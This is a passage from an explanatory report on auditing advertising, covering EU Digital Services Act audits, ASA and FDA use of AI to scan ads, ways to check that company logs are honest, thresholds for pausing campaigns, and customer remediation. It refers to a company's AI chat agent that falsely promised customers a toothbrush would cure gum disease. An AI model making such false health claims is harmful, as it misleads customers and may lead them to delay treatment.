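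### Who can do the audit?

A firm's own staff can read every record at any time, but they work for people who want the campaign to sell. An outside auditor has no sales target, but the firm chooses and pays the auditor and can replace it the next year. A regulator can demand records and impose penalties but can examine only a few campaigns closely. Academic researchers and journalists have the least reason to protect the firm, but they usually get to see the fewest records.

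The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to hire an independent auditor every year. No general law requires this of ordinary advertisers, but the detailed rules in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) are a useful model for smaller audits. A platform must give its auditor all the data needed for the audit, including personal data, and access to its staff, premises, computer systems and test environments. The platform may not influence the auditor's methods. It should avoid an auditor that has sold it related services, such as software development or even a one-off test of its content moderation.

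The rules on sampling are also sensible. The auditor must choose the sample without interference from the platform, make it representative of the whole audit period, and justify its size in the report. If a system personalises what people see, the auditor should consider the different groups this creates and, where relevant, minors and vulnerable people.

These rules leave the main conflict of interest in place because the platform still selects and pays its auditor. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond the Checkbox* of "audit capture", in which auditors come to depend on the companies they examine. Possible remedies include rotating auditors or paying them with public money.

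Since 29 October 2025, the act has also let approved outside researchers request non-public data from the largest platforms, under detailed common rules, to study risks to society. This access could help them study who receives harmful ads on Facebook, but not what a firm writes in its own emails.

### What the EU's audits checked

The samples in the first audits were small. Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025) found in *Doing Audits Right?* that EY, the accounting firm that audited Facebook, Instagram and Google's services, typically tested 25 items when there were more than 250 to choose from. If some failed, it tested at least 15 more. KPMG and Deloitte, which audited other platforms, published less detail about their sample sizes.

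Testing 25 items can be reasonable for a procedure that should work the same way every time, such as a manager signing a form, but 25 ads are too few to estimate reliably how often ads break the rules. If 1% of ads broke the rules, a random sample of 25 would have a 78% chance of containing no violations. Finding none would still be consistent with a violation rate of up to about 11%.

Solarova and colleagues read the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which covered August 2023 to June 2024. They looked at how the auditors had checked compliance with the ban on using sensitive data to target ads.

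| Platform | What the auditor relied on |
|---|---|
| YouTube | Advertisers could not select sensitive targeting options |
| Facebook and Instagram | Contracts made advertisers responsible for the data they used |
| TikTok | Software blocked ads that used forbidden keywords |

None of these checks could detect targeting the delivery system had learned on its own. The checks on advertising to minors had similar gaps. Meta's auditor accepted users' stated ages, and YouTube's auditor reported that the company sorted minors from adults "with reasonable accuracy" but did not publish an error rate. Solarova and colleagues could read only the public versions of the reports, so the auditors may have done more than this.

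TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted it could not test something, while other platforms received positive conclusions on thin evidence. A careful auditor could therefore make its client look worse than a careless one would.

In the next round of audits, negative opinions on ad archives fell from roughly 63% to 19%, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), which covers 23 reports. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the 63% probably combines several duties. For the basic duty to keep an archive, KPMG puts the earlier share of negative opinions at only 22%. Auditors still found missing ad labels, incomplete targeting information and weak procedures for reviewing the use of sensitive data. KPMG audits some of these platforms, so it isn't a neutral source.

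Auditors and regulators can also reach different conclusions. According to KPMG, X received no negative opinion on any individual duty in this round, although its overall opinion was negative because of open investigations. In December 2025 the Commission fined X, partly over its ad archive. The audit and the investigation may have covered different months, but the absence of negative opinions on individual duties did not guarantee that X would avoid a fine.

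The audits of researcher access were weaker still. No platform received a negative opinion, but KPMG reports that nobody had requested data under the main procedure during the audit period, so the auditors could only assess plans. For several social networks, they reached no conclusion because the Commission was still investigating. The Commission had issued preliminary findings on TikTok's researcher access in October 2025, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles.

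All this helps explain why the European Commission's study of October 2026 found that the act had not made it clearer how well platforms' ad safeguards work. A reader can learn from TikTok's audit that the platform blocks certain keywords, but not how many forbidden ads still get through. According to the study, advertisers also lack the information to keep their budgets away from fraudsters, and growing use of AI could make the market's problems worse.

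### Regulators that scan ads themselves

A regulator can avoid relying on a company's own records by collecting the ads itself. The UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), an independent body funded by the advertising industry, does this with software that gathers ads from social media, search engines and websites, along with influencers' posts. AI models flag possible violations. According to the ASA's *Active Ad Monitoring system*, human experts then decide whether to act.

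The system scanned 59.6 million ads in 2025, according to the ASA's *2025 objectives and KPIs*. That is about twice the earlier figure of 28 million, which the ASA dates to 2023 and the law firm RPC to 2024. According to RPC's *ASA & CAP 2025 Annual Report*, the share of the ASA's regulatory resources spent looking for problems before anyone complained rose from 5% in 2012 to 45% by the end of 2025.

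The ASA's *Annual Report 2025* counts 22,383 ads that advertisers changed or removed because of the ASA's work. Dividing this by the number of ads scanned would not give a violation rate, because many of the cases came from the year's 40,000 complaints. The scanning software also looks only for particular topics, such as weight-loss injections, and not for every possible fault.

In one trial, AI models screened nearly 6,000 alcohol ads from early 2025, and experts reviewed only the ads the models flagged. The ASA's *Pulse report alcohol advertising* concluded that around 96% of the ads were likely to follow the rules, but that figure counts ads as compliant if the models missed their violations. If they missed half of the violations, as Amazon's judge did with bad ad texts, the true figure would be about 92%. The experts could have estimated how many violations the models missed by also reading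 a few hundred unflagged ads.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates prescription drug advertising, has also signalled that it will rely more on AI to monitor ads, according to Pharmacy Times' *How the FDA Is Using AI to Monitor Drug Advertising*. It announced a crackdown on drug promotion on 9 September 2025, and a week later it had posted 75 letters to companies, according to Levy and Wicks's *FDA's Crackdown on Rx Drug Promotion Ramps Up with Release of Letters* (2025). In the first quarter of 2026, its drug promotion office posted only ten, according to Covington & Burling's *FDA Advertising and Promotion Enforcement Activities Update* (2026).

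These counts are weak evidence of how well the surveillance works, because they don't include how many ads the software checked, how many violations it missed, or whether the software or a person found each violation. A drop from 75 letters to 10 probably reflects the agency's priorities more than a sudden improvement in the ads.

Sidley's *New U.S. FDA Letter Contradicts Decades-Old Precedent on Prescription Drug Promotion* (2026) argues that one of the FDA's letters conflicts with a position the agency took more than 20 years ago. If so, software trained on the FDA's older decisions might have accepted the ad the FDA objected to. Automated monitors and companies' internal reviews both need updating whenever the regulator changes its position.

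Scanning public ads would not have uncovered the false promise about gum disease, because the toothbrush company's agent made it in private chats. Scanning also can't show why a person received an ad. A regulator still needs the company's log for both.

### Checking that the records are honest

A company can get a better audit result than its campaign deserves without forging anything. It could leave one channel out of the data, apply stricter settings while the auditor is watching, or concentrate on what it knows the auditor will test. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars until 2015, when regulators exposed software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test.

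After Meta removed scam ads from the library searches that Japanese regulators used, it added the tactic to a "general global playbook" for other markets, including the US, Europe and India, according to Reuters' *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026). Its staff wrote about managing the "prevalence perception" of scam ads. Meta disputes that removing the ads from its library misled anyone.

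If the company picks the messages to review, the auditor learns only about those messages. The auditor should instead draw them at random from the full log, after checking that the log is complete. Email services often charge by the number of messages, so their invoices provide an independent count. If the company paid for 2 million emails and the log contains 1.8 million, the auditor should find the missing 200,000 before reading any messages.

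A company that knows an audit will cover the first week of March can add reviewers for that week only. An auditor with permanent access to the log can check random dates without notice, and can use the version records to see whether the settings changed around earlier audits. Repeated checks also suit systems that keep changing. Solarova and colleagues describe a TikTok feature that explained why users saw a video. It had disappeared by the time they wrote their paper.

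An auditor can test the review process by writing 100 messages that break the rules and slipping them into the review queue. If the review catches 80, its recall on messages of this kind is about 80%, with a 95% interval of roughly 71% to 87%. This takes far less reading than searching for rare violations in real traffic. The planted messages have to resemble real ones, and someone outside the review team must make sure they never reach customers. The test covers only the kinds of fault the auditor thought to plant, so the auditor still needs random samples of real messages to find others.

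Planted accounts can test a company's explanations in the same way. In research that Solarova and colleagues cite, TikTok told accounts they were seeing certain videos because "You commented on similar videos", though those accounts had never posted a comment. It gave this reason for 34% of the videos. The researchers knew it was false because they controlled the accounts, but an auditor relying on TikTok's explanations would have had no reason to doubt them.

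An auditor needs messages collected from recipients to check the company's log. The auditor can add 200 invented customers to the mailing list and compare the emails they receive with the log. If all 200 emails appear in the log word for word, the auditor can be 95% confident that less than about 1.5% of emails are missing or altered, as long as the company couldn't tell which customers were invented. For ads, volunteers can supply the records to compare. *A Year Under the DSA* (2026) studied 48,511 notices that told users why they were seeing an ad, alongside the public archives of Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X.

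Such comparisons work best soon after delivery. Sekwenz and colleagues cite a finding that about 2% of social media posts become unavailable each month during the first 18 months, or roughly 30% in total. As with X's ad archive, the remaining posts probably look better than the original set.

### When to pause a campaign

An audit protects people only if its findings change what the campaign does. The company should decide in advance which findings will stop messages.

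A single confirmed case of a dangerous claim, such as a promise to cure gum disease, should be enough for the company to act. It should immediately stop every message that makes the claim and switch the chat agent to approved answers on the subject. If messages are missing from the log, the company should pause the whole campaign, because the other checks depend on the log.

For less serious faults, one bad message may not justify a pause. Suppose the company reads 300 random messages a day, which takes about an hour and 40 minutes, and 0.5% of messages usually contain a minor fault. The table shows what would happen with three thresholds for pausing.

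| Pause if the daily sample contains at least | Chance of a needless pause within 30 days | Chance of pausing on the first day if the rate rises to 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 faults | 43% | 95% |
| 6 faults | 12% | 89% |
| 7 faults | 3% | 80% |

Six is probably a better threshold than five here. Five looks strict enough for one day, but 30 daily checks create many chances for a false alarm, and managers would soon want to switch the rule off if the campaign kept stopping for no good reason. A threshold of six would still catch most sudden increases on the first day.

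Waiting for a regulator would take much longer. According to Pharmacy Times, the FDA gives a company 15 days to respond to a letter, and the correction itself can take weeks or months. An email campaign could reach every customer in that time.

### Telling people and putting things right

Pausing the campaign doesn't help the 2,000 customers who already believe that a toothbrush will cure their gum disease. The company should tell them that the claim was false, advise them to see a dentist, and explain how to get a refund. Costello and colleagues found that later corrections reversed false beliefs, which suggests that such a notice can work. It should not contain a sales offer or reveal health details to anyone else who might read it.

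EU law already requires something similar of online marketplaces. When a marketplace learns that a trader has sold an illegal product or service through it, it must tell the people who bought it in the previous six months, including about any means of redress. If it lacks their contact details, it must publish a notice. KPMG found that most marketplaces received positive audit opinions on this duty, but some public notices were late. Auditors sometimes could not reach a conclusion because the records were incomplete.

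Platforms have more trouble replying to individual reports. People who report illegal content are entitled to a prompt decision and information about how to challenge it. In the latest audits, 43% of the opinions on this duty were negative, up from 15% a year earlier. This was the worst result for any duty.

Consumers in the EU harmed by an unfair commercial practice can seek compensation and, where appropriate, a lower price or cancellation of the contract. The toothbrush company should not make each customer prove what the chat agent wrote. It can use its own log to find everyone who received the promise and then bought a brush, and offer them a refund without waiting for complaints. Someone who delayed treatment, like the customer who complained in November, may be owed much more than a refund.
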